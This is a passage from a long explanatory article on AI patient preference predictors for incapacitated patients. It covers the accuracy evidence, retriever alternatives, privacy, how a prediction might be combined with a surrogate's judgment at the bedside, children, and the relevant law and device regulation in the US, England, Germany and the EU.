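| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics improved accuracy by about one percentage point over guessing the majority answer, and an interview improved it by ten. In another test, the researchers trained a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions. It reached 62.2% accuracy with demographics and 75.2% with interviews and survey answers. Both versions were trained, so the 13-point difference comes from knowing more about the person.

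The original 2024 results are better known and easier to misread. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) gives them as about 85% with interviews and 70% with demographics, and explains that they are normalised, meaning that the researchers divided the model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. On this scale, the interview model's 69.4% in the revised results would be 87%. Earp and colleagues describe the measure correctly, but then say that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most human surrogates. The 68% for surrogates isn't normalised, so the comparison makes the model look far better than it is.

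Comparing 69.4% with 68% would not be fair either. Many of the survey's questions have more than two answers, and random guessing gets only 35% of them right, whereas surrogates usually answered yes-or-no questions. The gain over demographics is more useful for medicine.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) found similar accuracy in a different sample. It gave language models each person's answers to several hundred questions, and the models predicted further answers with 71.7% accuracy, or 87.7% of the rate at which people gave the same answer when asked again. The main comparison was with random guessing, so the result supports the general level of accuracy but doesn't show how much the personal answers improved on predictions from demographics alone.

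In the study by Park and colleagues, interviews and survey answers did not help models predict what people did in economic games with real money. The average error was 0.29 with interviews and survey answers and 0.27 with demographics, compared with 0.21 when people played again two weeks later. This is a warning for medicine, because choosing CPR on a questionnaire is probably more like stating an attitude than playing for money. A real treatment decision has real consequences, and nobody knows whether it would be as predictable as an attitude.

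### Reading the evidence directly

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personal data can't make prediction worthwhile. If a patient's messages and records contain evidence about the decision, her family and doctors should read it themselves, so they don't need a P4. If there is no such evidence, the model will still produce an answer based on patterns in other people's text. Like a demographic predictor, it will then be inferring her preference from other people, but her family may believe the answer came from her.

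Marchegiani imagines Alice, who is unconscious with brain damage after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. A month earlier, during a long conversation about a right-to-die case, she had messaged a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A P4 could correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but the message is more informative because her family can see when she wrote it, to whom and how seriously.

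In another version of the case, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that considers withdrawing life support a sin, and she often repeated this view. Recently she told a friend that she had doubts, but she hid them from her family. A fine-tuned model would tend to reproduce the view she expressed most often in her messages, which she may no longer hold. Giving more weight to private or recent messages would not help, because she expressed both views in private around the same time.

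Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a patient preference retriever. This program would convert each passage of the patient's text into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings had similar numbers. It would then find the passages closest to a statement in favour of the treatment and those closest to a statement against it. It would show both sets word for word, with dates and links to the originals, and the family and doctors would decide what the passages meant.

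This is clearly better than a P4 when the patient said something direct about the decision. But some of the argument applies only to fine-tuning, which mixes all the text together and makes it practically impossible to trace an answer to its source. With prompting, the model can receive each message with its date and recipient. Marchegiani objects that years of messages would not fit into a prompt, but a retriever could select which passages to include.

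The dilemma is less convincing when the evidence consists of many weak clues. Suppose that half of all patients refuse a treatment, and that a patient has made five remarks, each 1.5 times as common among people who refuse it as among people who want it. One such remark raises the chance of refusal from 50% to 60%. If the remarks are independent, all five raise it to about 88%. Remarks by the same person usually overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but a model could still extract more information from them than a family could by reading them. The family might also read their own wishes into the remarks, as the research on projection suggests.

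A retriever's output needs interpretation too. Marchegiani's example output for Alice lists her registration as an organ donor as evidence against life support, and "My faith is a big part of who I am" as evidence for it. Neither mentions life support, so sorting them this way again relies on group data, in the form of assumptions about what donors and religious people tend to want.

In Park and colleagues' study, the interviews raised accuracy by nine points over demographics, even though the researchers had removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview. So at least for social attitudes, what people say about their lives can help to predict an opinion they did not state. This is also evidence against the claim that a model is useful only when the text already contains the answer. There is no comparably large test for treatment preferences.

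Marchegiani accepts that a P4's accuracy in such cases is an empirical question, and says that researchers should compare it with a retriever as well as with surrogates. They could give some surrogates the quotations, others the prediction and others both, then see which group's decisions best matched what the patients had said they wanted. Marchegiani thinks a P4 would have to perform much better to make up for being harder to check.

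None of these tools should write in the patient's voice. A fine-tuned model could easily produce a sentence such as "I'm scared of dying" in a mother's style. Her children would find that upsetting, and they might trust it because it sounded like her, even if nothing she wrote supported it.

### Falling back on the average

Starke and Jox worry that a P4 might return to the views most common in the underlying model's training text, even after fine-tuning on text from a patient who held the opposite view. Earp and colleagues reply that this is a technical problem. Builders can choose how much of the model to retrain and how many times to train it on the patient's text, and only experiments can show which settings work.

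Experiments so far suggest that personal data reduces the problem but does not remove it. When Park and colleagues used only demographics, the simulated people's answers varied less than real people's. Adding interviews and survey answers closed 57% of that gap. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested four models on clinical cases that varied the patient's stated values. The models' recommendations shifted only modestly, and the models differed in how aggressive a treatment they tended to recommend by default.

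According to the 2024 proposal, a P4 with enough personal information would not need the patient to resemble other people from a similar background. That is true only if the model uses the information for more than inferring demographics. Overall accuracy can't show whether it does, because personal text also reveals demographic facts. If a woman's emails mention her grandchildren, her church and her old job as a teacher, a model could guess her age, religion and education, then predict what most such women want.

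Several tests could separate the two:

1. **Extract the group facts.** Have someone list the demographic characteristics that the text reveals, and give the model only that list. If accuracy is just as high, the rest of the text adds nothing.
2. **Swap the texts.** Predict each person's answer from the writing of someone else with the same recorded characteristics. A model that uses individual values should do worse with the wrong person's text.
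3. **Change one statement.** Reverse a remark about, say, being dependent on others, and leave everything else alone. The prediction should move in the right direction, and by a sensible amount. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* used a version of this test, and also had the models report whether the patient's values had influenced them. This makes it possible to check such reports against what the recommendations actually did.
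4. **Remove direct statements about treatment.** If accuracy collapses, the model was mainly finding quotations, and a retriever could do that more openly.
5. **Score atypical patients separately.** A model that falls back on the average will do well for most people and badly for them.

Suppose a model is right 63% of the time with recorded demographics, 67% with a matched stranger's writing and 72% with the person's own writing. About four of the nine points gained would come from what similar people's writing has in common, and five from something more individual. Park and colleagues' main comparison doesn't separate the two. Their interviews would have revealed many facts about people's social groups that were missing from the demographic profile, so some of the nine-point gain may come from better group data.

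Researchers should also avoid relying on accuracy when most people give the same answer. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) tested language models that predicted how effective a person would find a health message. Accuracy hardly changed with the number of earlier ratings from that person, even when there were only one to seven. The paper suggests that a few ratings may therefore be enough, but it also notes that measures more sensitive to an uneven split of answers varied more. A model that mostly predicts the common answer would also have stable accuracy, even if it learned little about the individual.

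The data for a better test may already exist. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) used the European ageing survey behind the Swiss studies to compare agents given only demographics with agents also given people's survey answers. It studied attitudes to retirement, but researchers could run the same comparison on the Swiss answers about CPR. They could also add the swapped-text test by exchanging survey answers between similar people.

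### Online posts and private messages

Many critics object to training a P4 on social media because people post a version of their lives that they want others to see. Earp and colleagues reply that a P4 doesn't have to use social media. They also cite research in which people who felt more able to express their "true self" online posted more often and more personally, a finding that might help identify users whose posts are more revealing. They add that people can also misrepresent themselves in advance care planning, for example by exaggerating their religious commitment in front of family.

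The first reply is the strongest. Posting often and emotionally doesn't show that someone's posts are a good guide to whether she would want a ventilator. The comparison with care planning is partly fair, but someone discussing CPR with her doctor knows that she is talking about CPR. Posts about holidays and politics might still contain useful clues, but anyone building a predictor should have to show that such posts improve its predictions before including them.

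Patients may be more honest in private messages, but using those messages creates a bigger privacy problem. Searching them for views on life support could reveal a patient's sexual orientation or an affair to the relatives she had hidden it from. Her messages also contain the secrets of other people, who have not agreed to the search.

Earp and colleagues want patients to choose in advance which sources a P4 may use. If a patient gave no instructions, her surrogate could consent for her, or the model could use only public information. They also suggest running the model on a local computer so that nobody has to send the data to an outside company, but this would not keep the data private from the patient's family.

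Marchegiani admits that a retriever is worse for privacy than a P4 because it shows messages word for word. However, a P4 that gives checkable reasons has much the same problem. To verify the reason in Earp and colleagues' example, the family would have to read John's email. If the email stays hidden, they can't tell whether it exists, and language models sometimes cite sources that don't. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the material first. This would take some time, but it would work for either tool, and the reviewer could pass on the remark about life support without the rest of the conversation.

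### Helping people decide in advance

Another objection is that the effort spent on predictors should go into advance care planning, in which people discuss their values and treatment wishes with health professionals while they still have capacity. Funer and Hempeler don't oppose predictors for cases where planning has failed, but they want at least as much investment in making such cases rarer. The bioethicist Heidi Mertes compares advance directives to a simple hammer that would do the job more efficiently than a P4.

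Earp and colleagues answer that decades of effort have produced few directives and disappointing results. They cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning influences end-of-life decisions or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler acknowledge that the record is mixed but think better tools could improve it, such as apps that simulate future states of health, reminders in health records that prompt doctors to start the conversation, and registries that make directives easier to find. A review of web-based programmes found that users were satisfied, knew more and completed more documents. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that patients later got the treatment they wanted, and nobody has yet shown that for a P4 either.

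Which approach is worth the effort depends partly on where a P4 gets its data. Marchegiani argues that if patients have to answer detailed questions about treatment while they are well, they could spend the same time writing a directive. This is a good argument for the situations those questions cover, but a model might extend a patient's answers to a case she never considered. A P4 that uses old emails or health records requires nothing from the patient beforehand, so it could help people who never plan, though it would also have the weakest evidence about them.

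The two approaches can also work together. Funer and Hempeler suggest showing people a prediction while they can still accept, change or reject it. One proposed tool would show users what percentage of similar people choose CPR when the chance of surviving to leave hospital is above 30%. Others have suggested that a P4 could draft a directive for the person to correct. The main danger is that people will approve whatever is in the draft. Sim and colleagues' participants accepted the agent's recommendation in nine of the 19 cases where it contradicted their first choice. A planning tool should therefore record people's own answers before showing them a prediction, as ACPAgent did. If they change their minds after seeing the prediction, the tool should ask them again later.

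Planning with scenarios may be useful even if nobody uses the predictions. One of Sim and colleagues' participants said that, unlike a multiple-choice form, the scenarios showed how "minute nuances" could change her decision. Knowing those nuances would help a doctor who later has to interpret her directive.

### Which objections personal data would answer

Adding personal data can address the complaint about bare statistics if the patient's own views could have influenced those data. A patient's statement that she dreads dependence meets this condition, as Beth's remark did. Her shopping history is more like Anna's age. It is about her alone, but it might have been much the same whatever she thought about CPR.

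The same distinction matters for John, who wants others to reason about a patient in terms she would endorse. She would probably accept a prediction based on what she wrote about her faith, but not one based on her taste in takeaway food and horror films, Marchegiani's example of a correlation a model might pick up. With a fine-tuned model, nobody can be sure which of these produced the answer. So training a P4 on personal data wouldn't satisfy John unless its builders could show that it relied on the parts the patient would recognise as reasons.

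Mainz's objection about how patients want others to predict their preferences is easier to answer, at least for people who plan ahead. They can refuse a P4 altogether, or allow it to use their medical records but not their messages. According to the 2024 proposal, a P4 might also predict such wishes for people who never stated them. But this brings back Mainz's regress, because the hospital would be using a P4 to find out whether it may use one.

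Personal data helps least with the authorship objection. Annoni holds that respecting autonomy requires a preference that the patient expressed through an act of self-determination. Marchegiani replies that some messages meet this standard, such as a long exchange in which someone decides to become an organ donor. That may be right about organ donation, but if a model infers from the exchange that the person would refuse CPR, she has not made that decision herself.

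A patient's involvement in building the model could affect whether relying on it counts as her own decision. A woman might train an agent on medical scenarios, correct its mistakes and sign a directive asking her doctors to consult it in situations she had not foreseen. She would then have made a decision of her own, like someone who opts in to a PPP. If her son instead uploads her emails after her stroke, she has made no such decision, and the prediction is only evidence of what she would have wanted.

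## Using a prediction at the bedside

If a prediction is only evidence of what a patient would have wanted, her doctors have to weigh it against everything else they know about her. No hospital is known to use a predictor to guide treatment. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) report in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no clinic had adopted one in the 18 years since the first proposal. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, also reports that such systems had not reached clinical practice. Papers from as late as September 2026 still describe predictors as proposals. A hospital could try the procedure below, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

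### The order of steps

The evidence closest to the patient should come first and the prediction near the end.

1. Check whether the patient can decide, and look for a directive. If she is delirious and the decision can wait until she recovers, wait. If she can't decide but can still express a view, ask for it anyway. A directive that clearly covers the situation settles the matter, and nobody needs to run the model.
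2. Gather what she has said. Her family doctor, old hospital notes and care-home staff may all know something. Write down her words, the date and what she was talking about. Ahmad warns of a "frozen self" error, in which a system presents outdated values as current ones, and a remark from 20 years ago can mislead people in the same way.
3. Hear the surrogate. Ask what the patient would choose and why, which is a different question from what the surrogate wants for her. Write down the answer.
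4. Consult the prediction, unless the patient refused this in advance. Check that the model covers her condition and has been accurate for people like her, and look at the probability as well as the yes or no.
5. Decide, and set a date to reconsider if her condition could change.
6. Record why. The note should give the model's version, the facts that staff entered, the probability, the surrogate's view before and after seeing it, and the reason for the final choice.

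The record lets someone else check the decision later. It would also give researchers their first real data on whether predictions change what families choose.

*The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for AI tools in end-of-life care, similarly requires a clinician to explicitly authorise a tool's starting or withdrawing an end-of-life pathway. The hospital must also keep an audit trail and be able to reverse the step. The checklist cites the Liverpool Care Pathway, a well-meant British framework for the care of dying people. Staff applied it as a mandatory protocol, which contributed to harm, and it was withdrawn after an independent review. A predictor could go wrong in a similar way if staff treated step 4 as the real decision and rushed steps 2 and 3.

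### Whether the surrogate should see the number first

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because of two biases. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Experiments on these biases involved other kinds of decisions, so they can only suggest what would happen with families.

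The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

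The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice. But 12 errors in 40 is 30%, about the same as the best Swiss model's error rate on CPR. Most relatives have also never made such a decision, so they may be more like the inexperienced readers.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested whether it matters if people answer before or after seeing an AI recommendation. Trainee teachers in China chose responses to classroom situations and a reason for each. One group answered first and could revise after seeing the recommendation, while another saw the recommendation before answering. When the recommendation was misleading, the odds of a correct final answer were 1.9 times as high in the group that answered first. When it was good, that group did slightly worse, but the difference could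 have been due to chance.

That possible loss could matter because a useful predictor would be right most of the time, whereas half of Yan's recommendations were misleading. Even a small loss when the predictor is right could therefore cancel much of the gain when it is wrong.

A trial with doctors points the other way, if anything. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomised 70 American doctors to see an AI's opinion on difficult diagnoses either before or after giving their own. Average scores were 75% for doctors without AI, 82% for those who saw its opinion second and 85% for those who saw it first. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant overall, but the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about 9 percentage points.

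This result probably doesn't carry over to preference prediction. The AI scored higher than the unaided doctors, so moving towards its answer usually helped them. A demographic predictor is no more accurate than many relatives, so a daughter who replaces her own judgment with its prediction may be giving up the better answer.

A surrogate should say what she thinks the patient would want before she sees the prediction. That gives the doctors two separate sources of information about the patient, whereas an answer given after seeing the prediction may partly repeat it. She can then see the prediction if she wants to, and should be free to change her mind. A surrogate who has no idea what the patient would want need not invent an answer before seeing the prediction.

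If the predictor is a language model, the daughter's view may also influence the prediction. Everett and colleagues saw signs that their AI's analysis was influenced by the doctor's answers when it received them first, even though it had been instructed to analyze independently. Staff should therefore run a P4 before typing in anything the daughter has said about the decision, and keep the result hidden until she has given her view. An ordinary regression doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the facts in its formula.

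Another option is to show the prediction only when it contradicts the surrogate. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this with people judging whether two photographs showed the same person. They kept their answer 84% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, and 41% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. Overall, they were about as accurate as people shown the advice in other ways. A further disadvantage for families is that they would see a prediction only when it suggested they might be wrong.

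### Combining the prediction with a daughter's answer

Suppose a demographic predictor estimates a 30% chance that a man wants CPR. His daughter, who is right 70% of the time, says he wants it. A clinician can combine the two using Bayes' rule.

Imagine 100 patients like him, of whom 30 want CPR and 70 don't. If all of them had daughters like his, the daughters would correctly say yes for 21 of the 30 and wrongly say yes for 21 of the 70. So 42 patients would have a daughter who says yes, and half of them would want CPR:

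P(wants CPR | daughter says yes) = (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.21 / 0.42 = 50%

If she had said no, the chance would be 9 in 58, or about 16%.

This calculation assumes that, among patients who want the same thing, the daughter's answer doesn't depend on the facts the model has already used. If she says yes only because her father prays and has a partner, and the model has counted both, her answer adds nothing and the estimate should stay at 30%. But if she is thinking of how he fought to stay alive during an earlier illness, her answer adds information the model doesn't have.

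The calculation also assumes that she is equally good at recognising patients who want treatment and patients who refuse it. In the pain scenario that Moorman and colleagues studied, spouses were right about roughly 35% of those who wanted treatment and 84% of those who refused it. At those rates, her yes would raise the original estimate to 48%, almost the same as in the earlier calculation. Her no would lower the original estimate only to 25%, because relatives with those accuracy rates say no about most patients, including many who want treatment.

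A clear statement by the patient could matter more than either source. Suppose he told his doctor last year that he did not want CPR, and that people who refuse CPR are nine times as likely to say this as people who want it. If that evidence is independent too, the estimate falls from 50% to 10%. But if he understood the question and was deciding about his own future care, his doctors should follow his words rather than put them into a formula, unless they have good reason to think he changed his mind or meant a different situation. The formula is for vaguer evidence, such as Beth's remark about her uncle's ventilator.

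Doctors need a cut-off to decide what to do with an estimate of 50%. If letting him die against his wishes is three times as bad as attempting CPR against his wishes, the cut-off is 25%, and doctors would attempt CPR. They would also have attempted it at 30%, the estimate before the daughter spoke, so her answer would have changed the decision only if she had said no.

Staff can use the same arithmetic to find out whether they need a prediction. With the same cut-off and a daughter who says yes, the prediction would have to be below 12.5% to change the outcome. The simplest version of the Swiss model never gives a prediction that low, so running it in this case would only give the family another number to worry about.

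### When the prediction and the surrogate disagree

Suppose the patient is instead the 60-year-old man with a partner, whose predicted chance of wanting CPR is 78%, and his daughter says he would refuse. Combining her answer with the prediction in the same way gives a 60% chance that he wants CPR. A hospital that strictly followed this estimate would resuscitate him despite her answer.

Staff should first ask the surrogate why she thinks so. The 70% accuracy is an average for surrogates, and some have much better evidence than others. If she describes a conversation in which the patient talked about CPR, her answer should count for far more than the formula allows. If she says that she couldn't bear to see him on a machine, she has described her own feelings, and the doctor can gently ask again about his. Staff should also check that her answer and the model's prediction are about the same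 situation. The Swiss CPR question included no prognosis, so she may be picturing a much worse recovery than the survey respondents did.

Earp and colleagues see this kind of conversation as a possible benefit. A disagreement could prompt relatives to explain their reasoning and notice whether money, grief or their own values are influencing them. However, if doctors question only the relatives who disagree with the prediction, agreeing becomes easier than disagreeing. Doctors should ask every surrogate for reasons before anyone sees a prediction.

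Critics worry that families would have to justify disagreeing with the model's prediction. Earp and colleagues answer that families already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, and that they could choose not to consider the prediction. An anonymous reviewer of their paper objected that even an optional tool might make surrogates feel obliged to use it, especially if staff are distressed by decisions that seem to go against the patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues accept that this could happen and propose starting with small, controlled studies that measure how much pressure people feel to defer to the prediction.

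A family's option to decline a prediction protects them only if nobody on the ward has seen it. A nurse who knows that the model gave one option a 78% probability can't easily forget it while the patient's daughter argues for the other. The family should therefore decide whether to use the model before anyone runs it.

Biller-Andorno and two colleagues argue for a higher standard when a predictor is used to question surrogates' judgments or settle disputes among them. It should then be demonstrably more accurate than the surrogates. In predicting CPR preferences, the best Swiss model was only about 4 percentage points more accurate than the partners who gave an answer. That is a weak basis for overruling a particular daughter, who may know her father better than most people know their partners.

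If they still disagree, the hospital can bring in its ethics committee. Ahmad recommends this kind of structured human review whenever a clinician or relative contests a system's output. In the meantime, doctors should usually choose the option they can reverse, which is usually to continue treatment. Ahmad also considers a wrong recommendation not to resuscitate worse than a wrong recommendation to resuscitate. But continuing treatment harms the patient if it is painful and they didn't want it.

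Truog and Morrison, responding to the Swiss machine-learning study, argue against replacing surrogates. One can agree with them even if relatives predict poorly, because prediction is only part of what a surrogate does. A daughter can ask what a tracheostomy involves, notice that her father is in pain and change her mind when a scan brings bad news. If he appointed her, she also has authority that he gave her. A model could therefore predict his preferences more accurately than she does and still be unable to take her place. She may still be wrong about whether he would want CPR, however, and if she has no idea what he would want, her presence is no reason to ignore a well-tested prediction.

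Relatives can also disagree with each other, as the husband and parents of S did. A prediction could give one side a useful argument but make the other side feel outvoted by a machine. Drawing on Confucian ethics, Ahmad suggests that a system might help relatives negotiate instead of giving them a single predicted preference.

### Patients with nobody to speak for them

Earp and colleagues find it hard to imagine a better way than a P4, or something like it, to approximate the wishes of patients who have no surrogate. They add that these patients are especially vulnerable, and that hospitals should respond with safeguards rather than exclude them from such tools.

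Mr T had throat cancer and no family or friends, so without a prediction, doctors who barely knew him would have to decide for him. A predictor could be useful to him even if it were less accurate than a close relative. It would still have to be more accurate than assuming he wants what most patients want, and on CPR the Swiss data suggest that demographic facts alone improve on that assumption by perhaps 4 or 5 percentage points. His doctors could easily learn more from his old notes or from someone who used to care for him.

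Mr T also has nobody to challenge a prediction about him. Ahmad's safeguards depend on a clinician or relative objecting, and the treating team may not object because they are glad to have an answer. The hospital should therefore appoint someone outside the team to search for anything Mr T said about his wishes and check the facts that staff entered. This person should also be free to argue against the prediction.

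### Emergencies and severe brain injury

Earp and colleagues claim speed as an advantage of a P4, but speed is of little use when a patient's heart stops. Staff have to start CPR at once, and they usually attempt it by default. A prediction could affect that decision only if someone had obtained and discussed it earlier, for example when the patient was admitted. In other emergencies, doctors may have an hour to find a relative. If they can't find one, they can begin treatment and spend the following days learning what the patient would want. A prediction is more useful during those days than in the first few minutes.

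Ferrario and colleagues use neuro-intensive care, the treatment of severe brain injuries, to explain why no clinic has adopted a predictor. They blame a "substitutive design fallacy". In their view, researchers have built predictors as elaborate copies of advance directives, which state a few general preferences and ignore the care setting, the time available and the people involved. Making such a model more accurate would not make it fit the decisions doctors face.

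This criticism is fair, but a lack of testing may better explain why hospitals haven't adopted these predictions. The Swiss machine-learning study appeared only in 2025 and covered one question, so hospitals had nothing well tested to adopt.

Brain injury shows why a general preference isn't enough. In *Goal-Concordant Care After Severe Acute Brain Injury*, researchers followed 214 patients in intensive care and asked their families what the patients would want.

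| Focus of care | What the family said the patient would want | What the family said the patient was receiving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extending life | 118 (55%) | 165 (77%) |
| Comfort and quality of life | 71 (33%) | 23 (11%) |
| Unsure | 25 (12%) | 16 (7%) |

Of the 71 patients whose families said they would have wanted comfort, at least 48 were receiving care that the families did not describe as focused on comfort. A predictor could help most directly with the 25 patients whose families were unsure what they would have wanted. It would help the 48 much less, because their families already had a view and the care didn't match it. Some of that mismatch may be reasonable, since doctors often keep treating until they know how much a patient is likely to recover.

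The likely recovery matters a great deal to patients. *Retrospective agreement and consent to neurocritical care is influenced by functional outcome* examined whether people agreed, looking back, with the intensive treatment they had received for acute neurological disease. Agreement was high among those who had recovered well and lowest among those who survived in poor condition, especially after a stroke. They might have answered differently before treatment, but their answers still suggest that the question "Would she want intensive care?" has no single answer while the outcome is unknown.

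A more useful predictor for the stroke patient in the coma would give a separate probability for each outcome. It might estimate, for example, that 90% of similar people would accept treatment likely to let them live independently, but only 20% would accept it if they would probably never recognise their family again. Her doctors should update the prediction made on the day of her stroke, moving from one figure towards the other as scans and examinations make her prognosis clearer.

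### Best-interests decisions

In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that predictors could make best-interests decisions more accurate, more consistent and faster. They say such decisions are common in intensive care, so the benefit could be large. They also think that even an implausibly strong version of the objection that predictors rely on impersonal information would not rule out this use.

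That objection is weaker for a best-interests decision, which isn't meant to reproduce the patient's own choice. Survey data from people in a similar condition may be a better guide to what a reasonable person would want than a tired doctor's intuition. A hospital that used such data might also treat similar patients more consistently, instead of letting the outcome depend on who is on duty.

Accuracy is harder to demonstrate than Weissglass and colleagues' proposal suggests. There is no answer key for patients' best interests, so researchers would first have to agree on what counts as a correct decision. A model could also make decisions more consistent by repeating the same mistake, such as counting healthy respondents' fear of disability against every disabled patient.

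Weissglass and colleagues call best-interests decisions a "safe harbour", in which developers could improve predictors with relatively little controversy. That is reasonable if the prediction is one consideration among several, but it stops being safe if doctors give the prediction more weight than what they can see. A woman with dementia who enjoys her garden has current interests that her doctors should recognise without relying on survey data.

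### Children

A young child has never made considered decisions about treatment, so there are no earlier choices or settled values for a model to recover. In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Dominic Wilkinson, Julian Savulescu and Brian Earp ask whether a model could instead predict what the child will want as an adult.

They begin with Hannah, a 12-year-old with heart failure who refuses a transplant, although she will probably die within months without it. They based her on a British girl who later changed her mind, had the operation and said at 18 that she was glad she had. Correctly predicting that Hannah would change her mind too might seem to justify operating on her at 12.

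The three authors see several problems with this. Most evidence about later views can help predict whether Hannah will be glad of what happened, but not what the adult Hannah would choose for her younger self. Treatment can also change the person who later judges it, as when a teenager endorses a treatment because she has built an identity around it. Or she may regret whichever option was chosen because both were bad. The evidence also comes mostly from those who lived, since a child who dies after refusing a transplant can't report regret or satisfaction.

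They conclude that predicted future preferences can't support substituted judgment for children as earlier preferences can for adults. What remains depends on the child's capacity:

- If an adolescent can already decide, the standard view gives her a right to be wrong, so a prediction of regret should not override her. It might still help her think.
- If a child can't decide yet but will be able to later, a prediction may play a supporting part in judging her best interests. The authors think the case for prediction is strongest here.
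- If a child will never be able to decide, they consider prediction of future preferences inappropriate, because she will have no future autonomous view and nobody could ever check the result.

For very young children, a model might have only population data, so its prediction of the values a child will hold as an adult would rest largely on her parents' background. It might predict from the religion of a four-year-old's parents that she will grow up to refuse blood transfusions, but that would be a terrible reason to withhold one now.

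### Whether a prediction relieves families

Many surrogates experience regret, depressive symptoms and post-traumatic stress disorder after making treatment decisions for a patient, according to GeriPal, a podcast on palliative care. David Wendler hopes that a predictor would help. He told Kusterbeck, a journalist at Relias Media, that a surrogate could rely on the predictor instead of feeling wholly responsible for the decision.

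This is plausible, but no study has yet shown it. Earp and colleagues say only that a P4 might ease the burden. They acknowledge that a conflict between the surrogate and the prediction could cause stress, and they want researchers to test this.

Such conflicts would be common. If a surrogate and a model were each right 70% of the time and made their errors independently, they would agree in 58% of cases and disagree in 42%. Many families who agreed with the model would probably feel relieved, although both would be wrong in about 16% of the cases where they agreed. The other families would learn that the model's prediction contradicted their own judgment of what the patient would want.

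A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning families to see a prediction or not, then measuring their distress several months later. It should report results separately for families who decided against the prediction. A small average benefit could hide serious harm to them, particularly if the patient died and they wondered afterward whether the prediction had been right.

### What the law asks for

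The laws on incapacitated patients in the United States, England and Germany all give priority to evidence about the individual, but they differ in how far they allow anything else to be considered.

In the United States, the rules vary by state. In *Cruzan* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed Missouri to require "clear and convincing evidence" of a patient's own wishes before her family could stop tube feeding. Missouri's highest court had found even her remarks to a housemate too unreliable. A demographic prediction would almost certainly fail this test because it contains nothing the patient said. Other states are less strict. New York's Family Health Care Decisions Act requires surrogates to follow the patient's wishes, including her religious and moral beliefs, or her best interests if they can't reasonably determine her wishes. A surrogate there could probably consider a prediction alongside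 other evidence, although the federal non-discrimination rule would still apply to the hospital.

English law applies a broad best-interests standard. Under section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, the decision-maker must consider the patient's past and present wishes and feelings, especially any written statement, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her. The Supreme Court held in *Aintree v James* (2013) that the test's purpose is to consider matters from the patient's point of view. A relative has no automatic power to decide, but the doctor must consult those close to the patient where practicable. If a patient facing serious treatment has nobody suitable to consult, the hospital must normally involve an independent advocate, who could do much of the checking suggested for Mr T.

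Section 4 also matters to anyone building a demographic predictor, because it forbids judging a person's best interests merely on the basis of her age or appearance, or of a condition that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions about her. A doctor who considered a prediction together with evidence from the patient's family would probably comply, but one who relied on a model that used little except age and sex would be in a much weaker position.

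German law is the most explicit about the kind of evidence it requires. Under section 1827 of the Civil Code, if no directive fits the situation, the representative must establish the patient's treatment wishes or presumed will from concrete indications, including her earlier statements, ethical or religious convictions, and other personal values. Data on what most women her age want do not meet this requirement.

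A 1994 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice leaves a little room for using predictions. The court said that doctors may turn to general values if a careful search does not reveal the individual patient's presumed will, but it urged restraint and said that protecting life takes priority in cases of doubt. Survey data might help to show what those general values are, though the court was not thinking of a separate answer for each demographic group. Even on the most generous reading, doctors could use a prediction only after the search for individual evidence had failed, and the priority for life would make it difficult to use one to withhold treatment.

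### How regulators might class the software

A developer would also have to find out whether a predictor counts as a medical device. This isn't obvious because device laws mainly cover products for diagnosing, predicting or treating disease, and this software predicts preferences. But a developer who sells it to guide treatment decisions will find it hard to argue that it has no medical purpose.

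If a preference predictor counts as a medical device in the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation puts it in class IIa or higher because it informs treatment decisions. It falls in class III, the strictest, if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm, as a decision to withhold CPR could. Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system that is a medical device and needs an outside assessment is high-risk, which brings further duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The PALLI-AI checklist lists finding the correct class under that Act as a developer's responsibility. The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in late 2025, so a developer would need to check the current text.

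The United States exempts some decision-support software from device regulation under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, the software must support a health professional who can independently review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't rely mainly on the software. A regression that shows its inputs and weights might meet that condition. A fine-tuned language model probably would not, because nobody can trace its answer to particular evidence. The exemption also doesn't cover software meant for patients or their families, so a hospital could lose the exemption by giving the daughter the predictor to use herself, even if the same program would be exempt when her doctor used it.

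## Planning services and allocating resources from average preferences

A hospital can also use survey data on treatment preferences without consulting a prediction about any particular patient. Managers and doctors might use the same average in three ways:

- **Forecasting** how many people will want a service, so that there are enough beds and staff.
- **Setting a default plan** for a type of patient, which doctors follow unless a patient wants something else.
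- **Deciding** what one patient receives.

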